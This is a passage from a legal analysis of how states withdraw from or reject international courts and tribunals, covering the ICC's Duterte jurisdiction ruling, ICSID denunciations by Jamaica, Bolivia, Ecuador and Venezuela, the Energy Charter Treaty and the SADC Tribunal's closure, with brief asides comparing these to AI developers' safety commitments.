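The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal 37 days after Bensouda's announcement, and the Pre-Trial Chamber later found a direct relationship between the two events. But the judges did not settle how the withdrawal affected the court's jurisdiction until Duterte was in custody. The Philippine government had raised the issue on appeal in 2023, when it tried to stop the investigation. The appeal judges declined, by three votes to two, to consider the issue because the government had not argued it properly before the lower chamber. Ochoa's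 *A Not So Clean Break* adds that the appeal judges saw the government's earlier request to defer the investigation as an implicit acceptance of jurisdiction.

### What Article 127 keeps alive

Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a member can leave by writing to the UN Secretary-General. It remains a member for one year after the UN receives the notice, or longer if the notice names a later date. Leaving does not free the state from everything:

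- The state still owes whatever it came to owe as a member, including money.
- It must still cooperate with criminal investigations and proceedings that began before the withdrawal took effect.
- The court may continue to consider "any matter which was already under consideration" before the withdrawal took effect.

The cut-off is the day the withdrawal takes effect, not the day of the notice, so the Prosecutor still has a year after the notice to act.

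The Pre-Trial Chamber authorised the Philippine investigation two and a half years after the country left, so the duty to cooperate with investigations already under way at withdrawal was of little help. The case against Duterte depended on whether Bensouda's preliminary examination was a "matter" that "the Court" was considering before the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019.

### How the appeal judges reasoned

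The judges first distinguished the existence of jurisdiction from its exercise. A state accepts the court's jurisdiction by joining, and that jurisdiction exists until the state leaves. The court can exercise it only after a referral or the Prosecutor's own investigation triggers it. Except in cases referred by the Security Council, Article 12 allows the court to exercise jurisdiction if the crime took place in a state party or the suspect is a national of one.

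The judges held unanimously that a state must still be a member when the court exercises its jurisdiction. The Prosecutor's office had suggested that the present tense in Article 12 might be a drafting convenience or an oversight. The judges disagreed, noting that the article was perhaps the hardest compromise of the negotiation.

Duterte's lawyers had argued for this reading of Article 12, but they also needed the judges to accept that Article 127 didn't change it. They said Article 12 set the conditions for opening an investigation, and Article 127 only allowed an investigation already open to continue. The judges answered that they had to read the two articles together, because Article 127 deals specifically with withdrawal, which inevitably affects jurisdiction. Article 127 preserves the court's power to proceed if it was already considering a matter when the state left.

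The judges also noted that a 1994 draft of the statute had dealt with jurisdiction and withdrawal in the same provisions. That draft protected only "proceedings already commenced", while the final text covers "any matter", a broader phrase that more easily includes a preliminary examination.

The judges disagreed about what counts as a pending matter. The majority relied on the broad phrase "any matter". Duterte's lawyers pointed to the French text, which uses the narrower word *affaires*, and argued that the narrower meaning should prevail when language versions differ. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a court must choose the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. The majority described that purpose as ending impunity for the gravest international crimes.

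The defence also argued that a preliminary examination was too informal to count, since the Prosecutor could open one at will. The majority replied that the court's rules give the examination a definite structure. The Prosecutor must analyse the seriousness of the information received and may take testimony, sometimes with the judges' involvement. The Prosecutor must then either apply for authorisation to investigate, if there is a reasonable basis, or tell the people who supplied the information that there is not.

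The majority also took into account that Bensouda had opened the examination before the withdrawal, announced it publicly, taken procedural steps that led to some judicial rulings, and used the results to request an investigation. This makes weaker cases harder to predict. The defence pointed out that a Prosecutor need not announce an examination at all, and the majority did not decide whether a secret examination, or one that had barely begun, would also be enough.

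As a fallback, Duterte's lawyers argued that only the examination could continue after the Philippines left, and that opening an investigation was a separate matter. The majority treated the two as parts of a single procedure. This is sensible, because otherwise the Prosecutor could finish the examination but do nothing with the result.

Duterte's lawyers had a stronger argument about the words "the Court". They counted 52 places in the court's official texts where the term did not include the Prosecutor. The statute uses the full phrase "under consideration by the Court" in only one other place, Article 95, which concerns a challenge pending before judges.

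The majority gave three answers:

- Article 34 lists the Prosecutor's office as one of the court's four organs.
- Earlier in the same sentence of Article 127, states must keep cooperating with "the Court". The Prosecutor can request that cooperation, so the term includes the Prosecutor there and should keep the same meaning later in the sentence.
- Other articles also use the verb "consider" for the Prosecutor's work.

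These are good reasons for a broad reading, but the majority said little about Article 95. It held that the Pre-Trial Chamber did not have to compare every provision, which does not explain why the only matching phrase should mean something different.

The majority's last argument was that if preliminary examinations did not count, a government could give notice as soon as it learned of one and hope to be out before judges authorised an investigation. The defence replied that the year's notice already guarded against this. Bensouda could have applied within the year, and Duterte's lawyers complained that the Pre-Trial Chamber had never required an explanation for the delay. The majority thought that letting an examination run past the year struck a fair balance between a state's responsibilities as a member and its right to leave.

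The majority also said its reading gave states a clear timeline, since a right to withdraw would mean little if the court could exercise jurisdiction indefinitely. But the timeline covers only the start of an examination. Bensouda applied for authorisation more than two years after the Philippines left, and the majority set no deadline for applying.

The appeal judges rejected one of the Pre-Trial Chamber's arguments for jurisdiction. The chamber had treated the Philippines' request for a deferral and surrender of Duterte as support for its reading of Article 127. The judges called this an error because the government had kept insisting that the court had no jurisdiction. The error did not affect the result, but the correction means that other governments that have left can cooperate with the court without conceding that it has jurisdiction.

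### The dissent and Burundi's last two days

Lordkipanidze (2026), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze*, would have ended the case. He agreed with the majority about Article 12, but he thought a situation comes under the court's consideration only when a Pre-Trial Chamber authorises an investigation, because a preliminary examination is too informal to engage the court's jurisdiction. He also objected that the majority's approach would let the Prosecutor trigger jurisdiction indefinitely, and that a clause at the end of the treaty could not alter the carefully negotiated rules on jurisdiction.

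Lordkipanidze accepted that a government might withdraw to shield suspects. He believed the one-year notice period dealt with that risk because it gave the Prosecutor enough time to complete an examination and apply for authorisation, and the judges enough time to rule.

Burundi is the main evidence for this view. It gave notice in October 2016, and its withdrawal took effect on 27 October 2017. The Prosecutor applied under seal in September 2017 to open an investigation, and the judges authorised it on 25 October, two days before the withdrawal took effect. They held that Burundi's duty to cooperate with the investigation would continue after it left. Because they had ruled in time, they did not have to decide whether a preliminary examination alone would have been enough.

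But Burundi also shows how little time a year's notice can leave. The Prosecutor had opened that examination in April 2016, six months before Burundi gave notice, so she had about eighteen months. In the Philippines, only thirteen months passed between Bensouda's announcement and the withdrawal taking effect. The judges later took almost four months to rule on her application. To get a ruling at that pace before the withdrawal took effect, she would have had to apply by late November 2018, less than ten months after her announcement. Lordkipanidze did not explain why that would have been enough time to assess thousands of killings.

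The appeal judges were also stricter in one respect than the Burundi panel, which said in 2017 that the court's power over crimes committed during a state's membership had no time limit. The 2026 judgment ties that power to a matter already under consideration. If nobody has brought a country's situation before the Prosecutor or the judges by the time the country leaves, the court can apparently no longer act even on crimes committed while the country was a member. Exceptions include a Security Council referral or a suspect from another member state.

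### What an early or late starting point encourages

At the ICJ, a case becomes pending at seisin, normally the day the applicant files it. The ICC majority treated a matter as pending even before the Prosecutor had applied to the judges, while Lordkipanidze required the judges to have approved the application. A rule closer to the ICJ's would treat a matter as pending from the day the Prosecutor applies. The Prosecutor would then not lose a case because the judges were slow, but this rule would not have saved the case against Duterte.

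Under the majority's rule, a government gains less by withdrawing after it learns of an examination. It can keep the court from prosecuting crimes committed after it leaves, but not the earlier crimes that prompted the examination. To shield those too, it would have to give notice before an examination opened and hope that none opened during the following year.

The rule also gives the Prosecutor a reason to open examinations early and on little evidence, since this preserves jurisdiction with little downside. The Prosecutor faces no similar pressure to finish them, so a country could leave and still face an open inquiry for years.

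Under Lordkipanidze's rule, a government would have a reason to give notice of withdrawal as soon as an examination was announced, then withhold documents and witnesses for the twelve months until withdrawal took effect. The governments most able to obstruct an inquiry would therefore be the most likely to escape it. To avoid this, the Prosecutor might work in secret and apply to investigate before the evidence was ready. Judges would know that if they took the time to rule carefully, the ruling might come too late.

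The majority's rule is the better protection against evasion, although a deadline for completing examinations would answer much of the dissent. (A rule that prevented an AI developer from weakening its safety policy during a review would raise the same problem. The restriction could start when testing begins, when a test finds a dangerous capability, or only when someone formally establishes a breach.)

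### Announced exits and effective ones

By early December 2026, only Burundi and the Philippines had left the ICC. Five more of its 125 members had announced that they would leave, and Hungary had cancelled its withdrawal.

| State | Announced | UN received notice | Takes effect | ICC investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | September 2025 | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 | None public |
| Burkina Faso | September 2025 | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | None public |
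| Mali | September 2025 | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | Open since 2013 |
| Venezuela | 25 July 2026 | No date reported | One year after notice | Open |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 at the earliest | None known |
| Hungary | April 2025 | June 2025 | Cancelled in May 2026 | None known |

The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced their exit and called the court an instrument of "neo-colonial repression", according to Africanews' *Niger submits formal bid to leave ICC* (2026). They notified the UN nine months later. Under Article 127, withdrawal takes effect one year after written notice, so the delay extended their membership to June 2027. Venezuela's announcement likewise did not by itself start the one-year period.

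Leaving the court will not end the investigations that Mali and Venezuela face. Amnesty International (2026) notes that the court can continue its work on Mali after the withdrawal takes effect. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Venezuelan investigation, into possible crimes by security forces under former president Nicolás Maduro, will also continue. Both are full investigations that began while the states were members, so they should continue even on Lordkipanidze's view.

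The position of Niger, Burkina Faso and Chad is less certain. After the Duterte judgment, the court may be unable to act on crimes committed before a country's exit unless the Prosecutor opens an examination or another member refers the situation before that exit takes effect. ABC News' *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) is therefore too broad in stating that all crimes committed before Niger's departure remain within the court's jurisdiction. The Prosecutor and the remaining members have a reason to decide before mid-2027 whether any of the three countries needs examining.

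Human Rights Watch's *Sahel countries withdrawal from ICC betrays victims* (2026) notes that the notices from Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger did not mention the growing condemnation of atrocities by their own forces. Fear of prosecution may well have influenced them, but only Mali was publicly under investigation. The link between scrutiny and withdrawal is therefore weaker than at the African Court, where states left after decisions against them.

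The year's notice can also give voters time to replace the government that gave it, as happened in Hungary. Viktor Orbán's government announced its withdrawal in April 2025, during a visit by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who is under an ICC arrest warrant. The withdrawal was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, but parliament cancelled it in late May, after Orbán's election defeat.

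### Pressure from the United States

The United States has never been a member of the ICC and objects to its investigations of American personnel in Afghanistan and its warrants for Israeli leaders. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign against the court. Quell reports that Rubio promised to press members to withdraw, sanction organisations that work with the court and ban its staff from travelling to the United States. *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 22 September President Donald Trump called on all members to leave.

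Chad is the clearest case of a state responding to this pressure. Its foreign minister said that an American official had phoned on 23 July and asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Four days later, Chad announced that it was leaving. It also gave its own reasons. *Chad joins growing list of countries to withdraw from ICC* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Chad's complaint that the court's work was "limited and uneven" and focused on Africa.

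The campaign's influence on Venezuela is harder to judge. Venezuela announced its exit in the same month, six months after American forces had captured Maduro and during US-backed talks between the ruling party and the opposition. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had announced their departures long before Rubio's campaign began.

Article 127 was designed for a state that wants to escape scrutiny of its own conduct. It preserves open matters and delays departure by a year, but it cannot protect the court when a powerful outsider gives members a reason to leave. The court's presidency has no power to make members stay. It asked Chad and Venezuela to reconsider their withdrawals, according to AFP's *ICC calls on Chad, Venezuela to reconsider withdrawals* (2026).

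### Why Duterte reached The Hague

The ICC has no police force, so keeping jurisdiction does not guarantee a trial. The court acted in time to preserve its investigation in Burundi, but Ochoa reports that killings, torture and disappearances have continued there with almost complete impunity.

The Philippine government itself arrested Duterte. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had often denied that the court still had jurisdiction, but by March 2025 his political alliance with the Duterte family had collapsed. The Supreme Court had also said in 2021 that the Philippines still had obligations concerning crimes from its years of membership. The preliminary examination kept the case open until a government willing to hand Duterte over took office, much as Peru's pending cases outlasted Fujimori's presidency.

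Duterte, 81, pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity on 30 November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians', prosecutors say at ICC trial*, 2026). The counts cover his time as mayor of Davao City and as president. The charges include 84 killings, which prosecutors call a sample of a far higher toll (ABC News, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court*, 2026). Philippine police have acknowledged more than 6,000 deaths in the crackdown during his presidency, while human rights groups estimate up to 30,000. Duterte's lawyers say the killings do not amount to crimes against humanity and that he is too frail to take a full part in his defence, though an independent panel found him fit for trial. Prosecutors plan to call between 70 and 100 witnesses.

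## Jamaica, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela: consent that private investors can hold a state to

A government that wants a foreign company to build a mine or a factory often promises that independent arbitrators will settle any dispute between them. The company can enforce this promise without asking its home government to sue. Jamaica in 1974, and Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela between 2007 and 2012, tried to remove such promises from the World Bank's arbitration system. Jamaica had made its promises in signed contracts and could not withdraw them. Venezuela had made many of its promises in treaties, as open offers to investors, and tribunals have disagreed about when such an offer becomes binding.

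### How the ICSID Convention locks consent

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank group, administers these arbitrations under a 1965 treaty, the ICSID Convention. A state that joins the convention is bound to arbitrate only if it also consents in writing, either through an arbitration clause in a contract with the company or through an open offer to investors. The offer can be in a treaty or a national law, according to UNCTAD's *Consent to Arbitration*, a United Nations teaching module.

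The main rules on withdrawing consent are in two chapters of the convention, ICSID's *Jurisdiction of the Centre* and ICSID's *Final Provisions*:

- Under Article 25(1), once both parties have consented, neither may withdraw its consent unilaterally.
- Under Article 71, a state can leave the convention by written notice, which takes effect after six months.
- Under Article 72, the notice does not affect rights or obligations arising out of consent given before the World Bank received it.

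Article 72 goes further than the pending-case rule because it can protect an agreement under which nobody has yet filed a case. During the drafting, a delegate asked what would happen if a state signed a contract with a company, left the convention, and had a dispute with the company ten years later. Aron Broches, the World Bank lawyer who led the drafting, replied that if the contract had an arbitration clause and ran for twenty years, the state would still have to arbitrate.

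The investor also controls the claim, whereas Nottebohm needed Liechtenstein to sue for him. Every member of the convention must also enforce an award of money as if it were a final judgment of its own courts, so a company can pursue a state's assets abroad. (Who could enforce an AI developer's safety commitment is much less clear.)

### Jamaica's mining contracts

In 1968 Jamaica agreed that the American company Alcoa would build a refinery there and mine bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. The 25-year agreement ruled out further taxes on the operation and sent disputes to ICSID. Two other American companies, Kaiser and Reynolds, also mined bauxite in Jamaica and later brought similar claims.

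By 1974 Jamaica wanted more revenue, and talks with the companies failed. On 8 May it notified ICSID that the centre would no longer have jurisdiction over disputes about investments in "minerals or other natural resources". Shortly afterwards it enacted a levy that raised the taxes on Alcoa's mining from $2.2 million to $22.8 million, according to ICSID's *Alcoa Minerals of Jamaica, Inc. v. Government of Jamaica* (1975). Canada did much the same with fishing disputes twenty years later. Unlike Jamaica, which had signed contracts, Canada had kept the right to change its ICJ declaration at any time.

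The companies filed claims in June 1974. Jamaica refused to appoint an arbitrator or take part in the proceedings, so the chairman of ICSID's governing council made the missing appointments. The same three arbitrators heard all three cases and ruled on 6 July 1975 that they had jurisdiction. ICSID's *Kaiser Bauxite Company v. The Government of Jamaica* (1975) sets out their reasoning.

Jamaica had relied on Article 25(4) of the convention, which lets a state tell ICSID which kinds of dispute it would or would not consider submitting. The arbitrators held that such a notice only informs the centre and future investors. Jamaica and Kaiser had already consented in their contracts, so Article 25(1) prevented either from withdrawing that consent. The arbitrators thought the convention would otherwise lose most or all of its practical value.

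Kaiser's contract also required the arbitrators to ignore any later Jamaican law that altered the company's rights. Jamaica therefore could neither leave the tribunal nor pass a statute to change the rules the tribunal would apply.

Jamaica still had some room to resist. A 1974 amendment to *The Investment Disputes Awards (Enforcement) Act* (1966) excluded awards about natural resources from enforcement in Jamaica, although it could not bind courts elsewhere. Kaiser settled and dropped its case in February 1977, and the levy stayed in force. The ruling strengthened the company's bargaining position but did not restore the original tax terms.

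### Three states leave, and one returns

Bolivia was the first state to leave the convention altogether. *The ICSID Convention*, a commentary on the treaty, records that the World Bank received Bolivia's notice on 2 May 2007 and that the exit took effect on 3 November. A foreign shareholder in Bolivia's main telephone company filed a claim during those six months, but the parties ended the ICSID case before the arbitrators decided whether the claim was in time.

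Ecuador first tried Jamaica's method. In December 2007 it notified ICSID that it would not submit disputes about oil, gas and minerals. The tribunal in *Murphy v. Ecuador* held in 2010 that this notice could not undo the consent in Ecuador's investment treaty with the United States, though it dismissed the claim on another ground.

By then Ecuador had left. The World Bank received its notice of withdrawal on 6 July 2009, effective 7 January 2010 (ICSID, 2009). President Rafael Correa argued that the convention conflicted with a constitutional ban on ceding jurisdiction to international arbitrators, according to *Ecuador rejoins the ICSID Convention*, published by the research institute IISD.

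Ecuador also ended investment treaties with 16 countries. Cleary Gottlieb's *Ecuador Re-Ratifies the ICSID Convention*, a law firm memo, questions whether these withdrawals achieved what Ecuador wanted, because tribunals still ordered it to pay large sums. The oil company Occidental, for example, filed its claim in 2006 and won about $1.8 billion in October 2012, almost three years after Ecuador's exit. A review committee later cut the award to about $1 billion.

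Ecuador rejoined ICSID under a new president, Guillermo Lasso, who wanted to attract foreign investment. ICSID (2021) reported that Ecuador ratified the convention on 4 August 2021, with effect from 3 September. But rejoining did not revive the investment treaties Ecuador had ended, and the constitutional ban remained. In April 2024 voters rejected a proposal to allow international arbitration of investment disputes.

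Venezuela gave notice on 24 January 2012, after nationalising many foreign businesses, and its exit took effect on 25 July. Several investors filed claims between those dates, which forced tribunals to decide a question the Jamaican contracts had not raised.

### When a treaty offer becomes consent

Venezuela's treaties with the Netherlands and Barbados gave its "unconditional consent" to ICSID arbitration with investors from those countries. An investor that had not yet accepted this offer by 24 January 2012 had no contract like Alcoa's. *The Sound and Fury of Venezuela's ICSID Denunciation* (2021) identifies three possible dates on which Venezuela's offer could have lapsed:

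- 24 January 2012, when Venezuela gave notice;
- 25 July 2012, when its exit from ICSID took effect;
- the day the investment treaty stopped protecting existing investments, which under the Dutch treaty was no earlier than 1 November 2023.

| Case | When the investor accepted | In time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venoklim | 23 July 2012 | Yes | Dismissed in 2015 because Venezuelans controlled the company |
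| Blue Bank | 25 June 2012 | Yes | Dismissed in 2017 because the claimant, a trustee, had made no investment of its own |
| Fábrica de Vidrios | 20 July 2012 | No | Dismissed in 2017 |
| Smurfit | September 2011, by letter | Yes | Tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay in 2024 |

Bastin and Lee's *Venoklim Holding B. V. v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2015) describes Venoklim as the first public ruling on the effect of leaving ICSID. The arbitrators held that an investor could accept the offer until the six months ended. Their main reason, according to IISD's *Looking to Venezuela's Investment Law* (2015), was that Venezuela's reading would have made its exit immediate and deprived investors of legal certainty. They also held that an investor accepts on the day it files its request. ICSID did not register Venoklim's request until August, but a company should not lose its claim because of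 the centre's paperwork.

The ICSID tribunal in Blue Bank agreed. Its majority reasoned that the six-month period in Article 71 would have no meaning if withdrawal took effect at once. It also cited the ICJ's ruling that new cases could still be brought against Colombia during its one-year notice period.

The Fábrica de Vidrios case concerned two Venezuelan glass companies under Dutch ownership. ICSID received their request on the same day as Venoklim's, and they relied on the same Dutch treaty. But the ICSID tribunal held that they were six months too late. In its view, Article 71 governs the state's duties as a member, such as paying towards the centre's costs, while Article 72 governs its position in arbitrations. Article 72 saves "consent" given before the notice, and the arbitrators read this to mean an agreement that both sides had made. They gave three main reasons:

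- Article 72 also covers consent given by the departing state's own nationals. A private company does not make standing offers to arbitrate with foreign governments, so its consent always forms part of a complete agreement.
- Article 72 protects "rights or obligations". If a state repeals a law offering arbitration before any investor has accepted, the offer has created neither.
- Article 25 bases the centre's jurisdiction on the consent of both parties.

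The drafting record partly supports them. Broches told another delegate that a state's general offer would not bind it until an investor accepted, and that if the state denounced the convention first, "no investor could later bring a claim".

Wolters Kluwer's *When the Bell Doesn't Save You*, a blog post on the award, objects that the tribunal in effect let Venezuela leave at once. The arbitrators had answered that a state rarely leaves an important treaty without public debate, so investors are unlikely to be taken completely by surprise. In Venezuela's case, the warning came only about two weeks before the notice, when President Hugo Chávez said the country would not recognise ICSID's rulings.

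The tribunal was probably right that an unaccepted offer is not yet consent under Article 72, but that does not show that the offer lapsed on the day of the notice. Article 72 lists what survives a notice, and the arbitrators inferred that everything else ends when the state gives notice. Colombia drew the same kind of inference from the Pact of Bogotá, and the ICJ unanimously rejected it. Broches's answer does not settle the date either, because he did not say whether a state "denounces" the convention when it gives notice or when it leaves. The most natural reading is that an investor can accept the offer as long as the state is a member.

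The glass companies asked an ICSID committee to annul the award. In 2019 the committee refused, calling the tribunal's reading well reasoned. But it could not hear an appeal on the law, and ICSID tribunals do not bind one another, so the disagreement remains. *Contrasting awards around Venezuela's ICSID denunciation*, a summary by the law firm Fietta, adds that the tribunal in another case, Transban, agreed with the Venoklim and Blue Bank tribunals in the same month as the Fábrica de Vidrios award.

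Investors could avoid the problem by accepting early. The glass companies' Dutch parent had filed its own claim in 2011 and won compensation for its shareholding, equal to about 73% of what the two companies were seeking. An investor did not need an existing dispute to accept. In September 2011 Smurfit, a Dutch-registered packaging company, wrote to the Venezuelan authorities accepting ICSID arbitration for current and future disputes. Venezuela took over Smurfit's local businesses in 2018, and in August 2024 a tribunal ordered it to pay about $469 million in damages and costs, according to IISD's *Consent after denunciation*. The majority held that the letter had completed the agreement to arbitrate four months before Venezuela's notice of withdrawal.

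Howard Mann, the arbitrator Venezuela had appointed, dissented. He thought an investor could accept the treaty's offer only for a specific dispute. The treaty's wording partly supports him, since it provides for submitting disputes at the investor's request. On the majority's view, one letter preserved a claim over events that happened more than six years later.

### Italy and the Energy Charter Treaty's twenty years

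Smurfit also needed the Dutch treaty's survival clause. Venezuela had ended that treaty in 2008, but the clause protected existing investments for another fifteen years. The Barbados treaty had a similar ten-year clause.

The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in energy and lets investors take member states to arbitration, has one of the longest periods of protection after withdrawal. A state can leave on one year's notice, but under Article 47, investments made before the exit, unlike later ones, keep the treaty's protection for another twenty years.

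Italy gave notice in December 2014 and left the treaty on 1 January 2016, so it remains open to claims about older investments until 2036. The best-known claim came from Rockhopper, a British oil company. In August 2014 it had bought the owner of Ombrina Mare, an undeveloped oil field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy's parliament banned new oil and gas production near the coast in December 2015, and the government refused Rockhopper a production licence early in 2016. Rockhopper filed its claim in 2017, more than a year after Italy left.

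In August 2022 an ICSID tribunal awarded the company €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had failed to disclose relevant facts about his past. The survival clause was not a reason for the annulment.

A survival clause is of little use if the investor has no tribunal to go to. The Energy Charter Treaty offers several kinds of arbitration, some of which do not require the state to belong to ICSID. The Dutch treaty with Venezuela provided an alternative only for the period before Venezuela joined ICSID, so its fifteen-year survival clause did not help the glass companies once their tribunal decided that Venezuela's exit from ICSID had ended the offer to arbitrate.

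### Binding later governments

Critics object that survival clauses hold later governments and their voters to bad bargains. Italians who opposed drilling near their beaches could elect a parliament to ban it, but they could not end the treaty's protection for existing investors. A second concern, raised by the Fábrica de Vidrios tribunal, is that a departing state could face an unforeseeable number of cases for decades.

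The usual reply is that an investor cannot take back a finished refinery or power station. Before construction the government needs the company's money, and afterwards it has a reason to change the terms, as Jamaica did. If the government could cancel its promise at that point, it would attract little investment, or only on worse terms. The clause also leaves the government free to change its policy. Italy, for example, could ban drilling but risked having to compensate investors.

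This reply is strongest for a contract such as Alcoa's, where the company negotiated particular terms and relied on them when it built. It is weaker for a general treaty clause, which protects every qualifying investor, including those who never considered the treaty before investing. Rockhopper bought into Ombrina Mare after years of local opposition to the project, so it knew that Italian policy might change. The need to protect investors also does not explain why the period should be twenty years when other treaties set it at ten.

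States can shorten a survival clause if all the parties agree, but one government cannot do it alone. In June 2024 the European Union and 26 of its 27 members declared that the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause, including its twenty-year extension, had never applied to disputes between an EU investor and an EU state. Tribunals had mostly rejected that argument when individual governments raised it in pending cases.

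## Zimbabwe, Croatia and India: rejecting the tribunal itself

In 2024, 26 EU governments declared that the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause had never applied between them, thereby denying that they had ever consented to it. Zimbabwe, Croatia and India similarly rejected particular tribunals without using an exit clause. Zimbabwe said its tribunal had never been lawfully established, Croatia said secret contacts had ruined its arbitration, and India said the World Bank had set up a court the treaty did not allow. The tribunals dealing with Croatia and India rejected the objections and continued. Zimbabwe succeeded because the neighbouring governments closed its tribunal.

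### Zimbabwe objects after losing

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organisation, had 15 member states in 2010. Its tribunal sat in Windhoek, Namibia, and swore in its first judges in 2005. Individuals could sue their own governments there if national courts had failed them or were closed to them.

Zimbabwe had been taking over white-owned commercial farms since 2000. A 2005 constitutional amendment gave the state ownership of listed farms and barred the owners from challenging this in court. Mike Campbell, a farmer, went to the SADC Tribunal in October 2007, and 77 others later joined him. In *Campbell v. Zimbabwe*, decided on 28 November 2008, the judges held unanimously that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to a court and owed them compensation. By four votes to one, they also found racial discrimination. They ordered the government to leave the remaining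 farmers on their land and to compensate three it had already evicted.

When Zimbabwe defended the case, its lawyers argued that the SADC treaty set out only general aims and gave the judges no human rights standards to apply. In August 2009, after Zimbabwe had lost, its justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, said that the tribunal had no power over the country at all because too few states had ratified the tribunal's governing protocol.

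The original protocol did require ratification by two thirds of the members, but in 2001 the members amended the SADC treaty to make the protocol part of it, without separate ratification. Zimbabwe's own High Court considered the objection in *Gramara* in January 2010 and found that the tribunal had jurisdiction. It still refused to enforce the *Campbell* ruling, reasoning that enforcement would undermine land reform and so offend public policy. A legal review that SADC commissioned also concluded in 2011 that the tribunal was lawful.

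The timing weakened Zimbabwe's objection further. When Zimbabwe received the claim, it could have said that the court did not exist, but it argued its case first and raised the objection only nine months after the judgment. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ had held that decades of official listings and silence could make up for an unfinished ratification, and Zimbabwe had gone beyond silence by appearing in court.

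### The other governments close the tribunal

The SADC Tribunal could not enforce its rulings. It could only report a disobedient state to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state and government, and it did so more than once. In August 2010 the Summit responded by ordering a review of the tribunal instead of acting against Zimbabwe. It told the tribunal to accept no new cases and did not reappoint judges whose terms were expiring. In May 2011 the Summit stopped hearings in pending cases too. The leaders agreed in 2012 that a future tribunal should hear only disputes between states, and in August 2014 several of them signed a new protocol that did not let individuals bring cases.

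The pending-case rule did not help people with open claims, because it works only if there is still a court with judges to apply it.

A group of diamond investors sued Lesotho at the SADC Tribunal in 2009 over mining rights, but the tribunal closed before deciding their claim. They then took Lesotho to arbitration for its part in the closure. In 2016 the arbitrators found Lesotho responsible and ordered the creation of a new tribunal to hear the original claim. A Singapore court set that award aside, and Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in November 2018. It held that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction because the investors' right to take a dispute to the SADC Tribunal was not part of their investment in Lesotho.

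The governments could have lawfully abolished the tribunal. The SADC treaty allowed three quarters of the members to amend the treaty or dissolve any of its institutions. The leaders did neither, which had consequences in South Africa.

The Law Society of South Africa and a group of farmers challenged President Jacob Zuma's decisions to join the suspension and sign the 2014 protocol. On 11 December 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that both were unconstitutional, unlawful and irrational. Parliament had approved the SADC treaty, which committed South Africa to human rights and the rule of law in the region. The court reasoned that the president could not help other leaders disable the treaty's court while the treaty still provided for it, or give up South Africans' access to it. It ordered the president to withdraw the signature, and Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, did so in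 2019.

This unusual check on collective action came from outside the treaty. It worked because South Africa's constitution binds the president abroad as well as at home, and because private citizens could bring the case. But the ruling affected only South Africa's signature. The Constitutional Court could not instruct the other governments or reopen the tribunal, which had by then been inactive for more than seven years.

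No drafting could have fully protected the tribunal. States create an international court by agreement, and they can end it in the same way. A treaty can make this slower and more visible, for instance by requiring a large majority or a vote in each parliament. SADC's treaty had such a requirement, and the leaders went around it by leaving seats empty. Where appointments need everyone's agreement, a single government can do the same. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear a new appeal. (A review panel that AI developers jointly created and staffed would have the same weakness.)

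### Croatia and the leaked calls

Croatia had a much better reason to complain. Croatia and Slovenia had disagreed about their border since Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, especially in the small Bay of Piran, and Slovenia used its EU membership to hold up Croatia's entry. In November 2009 they agreed to let five arbitrators settle the border, and Slovenia dropped its objection. Each state chose one arbitrator, and the two states chose the other three together. Croatia joined the EU in July 2013, a year before the main hearing, so it got what it had bargained for before the arbitrators could give Slovenia a ruling.

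On 22 July 2015, newspapers published recordings of telephone calls between Jernej Sekolec, the arbitrator Slovenia had chosen, and Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's agents in the case. Sekolec had told Drenik about the tribunal's confidential discussions, and the two had talked about how to influence the other arbitrators. The calls also suggested that Slovenia would get most of what it wanted at sea. Sekolec and Drenik resigned the next day.

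Croatia's parliament voted unanimously on 29 July to leave the arbitration, and on 30 July the government notified Slovenia that it was ending the agreement. It relied on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state end a two-party treaty if the other side commits a material breach. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The arbitrator Croatia had chosen, Budislav Vukas, resigned.

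The case continued despite the departures. Slovenia named Ronny Abraham, then president of the ICJ, to replace Sekolec, but Abraham stepped down within days. In September the tribunal's president, Gilbert Guillaume, appointed Rolf Fife of Norway and Nicolas Michel of Switzerland to the two empty seats. The arbitrators invited both states to address Croatia's objection and held a hearing in March 2016, which Croatia did not attend.

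In a partial award of 30 June 2016, the tribunal first held that it could decide the matter. In the Indus dispute, the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) cites this holding as an example of the pending-case rule.

The arbitrators then agreed with Croatia that Slovenia had broken the arbitration agreement, but held that the breach did not entitle Croatia to end the agreement. Its purpose was to have an impartial tribunal settle the border with finality, and they thought this was still possible with two new members. They examined notes that Sekolec had passed to colleagues and found no facts or arguments beyond those the two governments had already put in the record.

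Croatia could fairly answer that replacing Sekolec did not remove his influence. Three of the five arbitrators had deliberated with him for months, and they were now helping to judge whether their own work was tainted. Nobody outside the tribunal checked their conclusion. They could have asked for five new arbitrators and a fresh hearing, which would have been a stronger remedy but would have caused a long delay.

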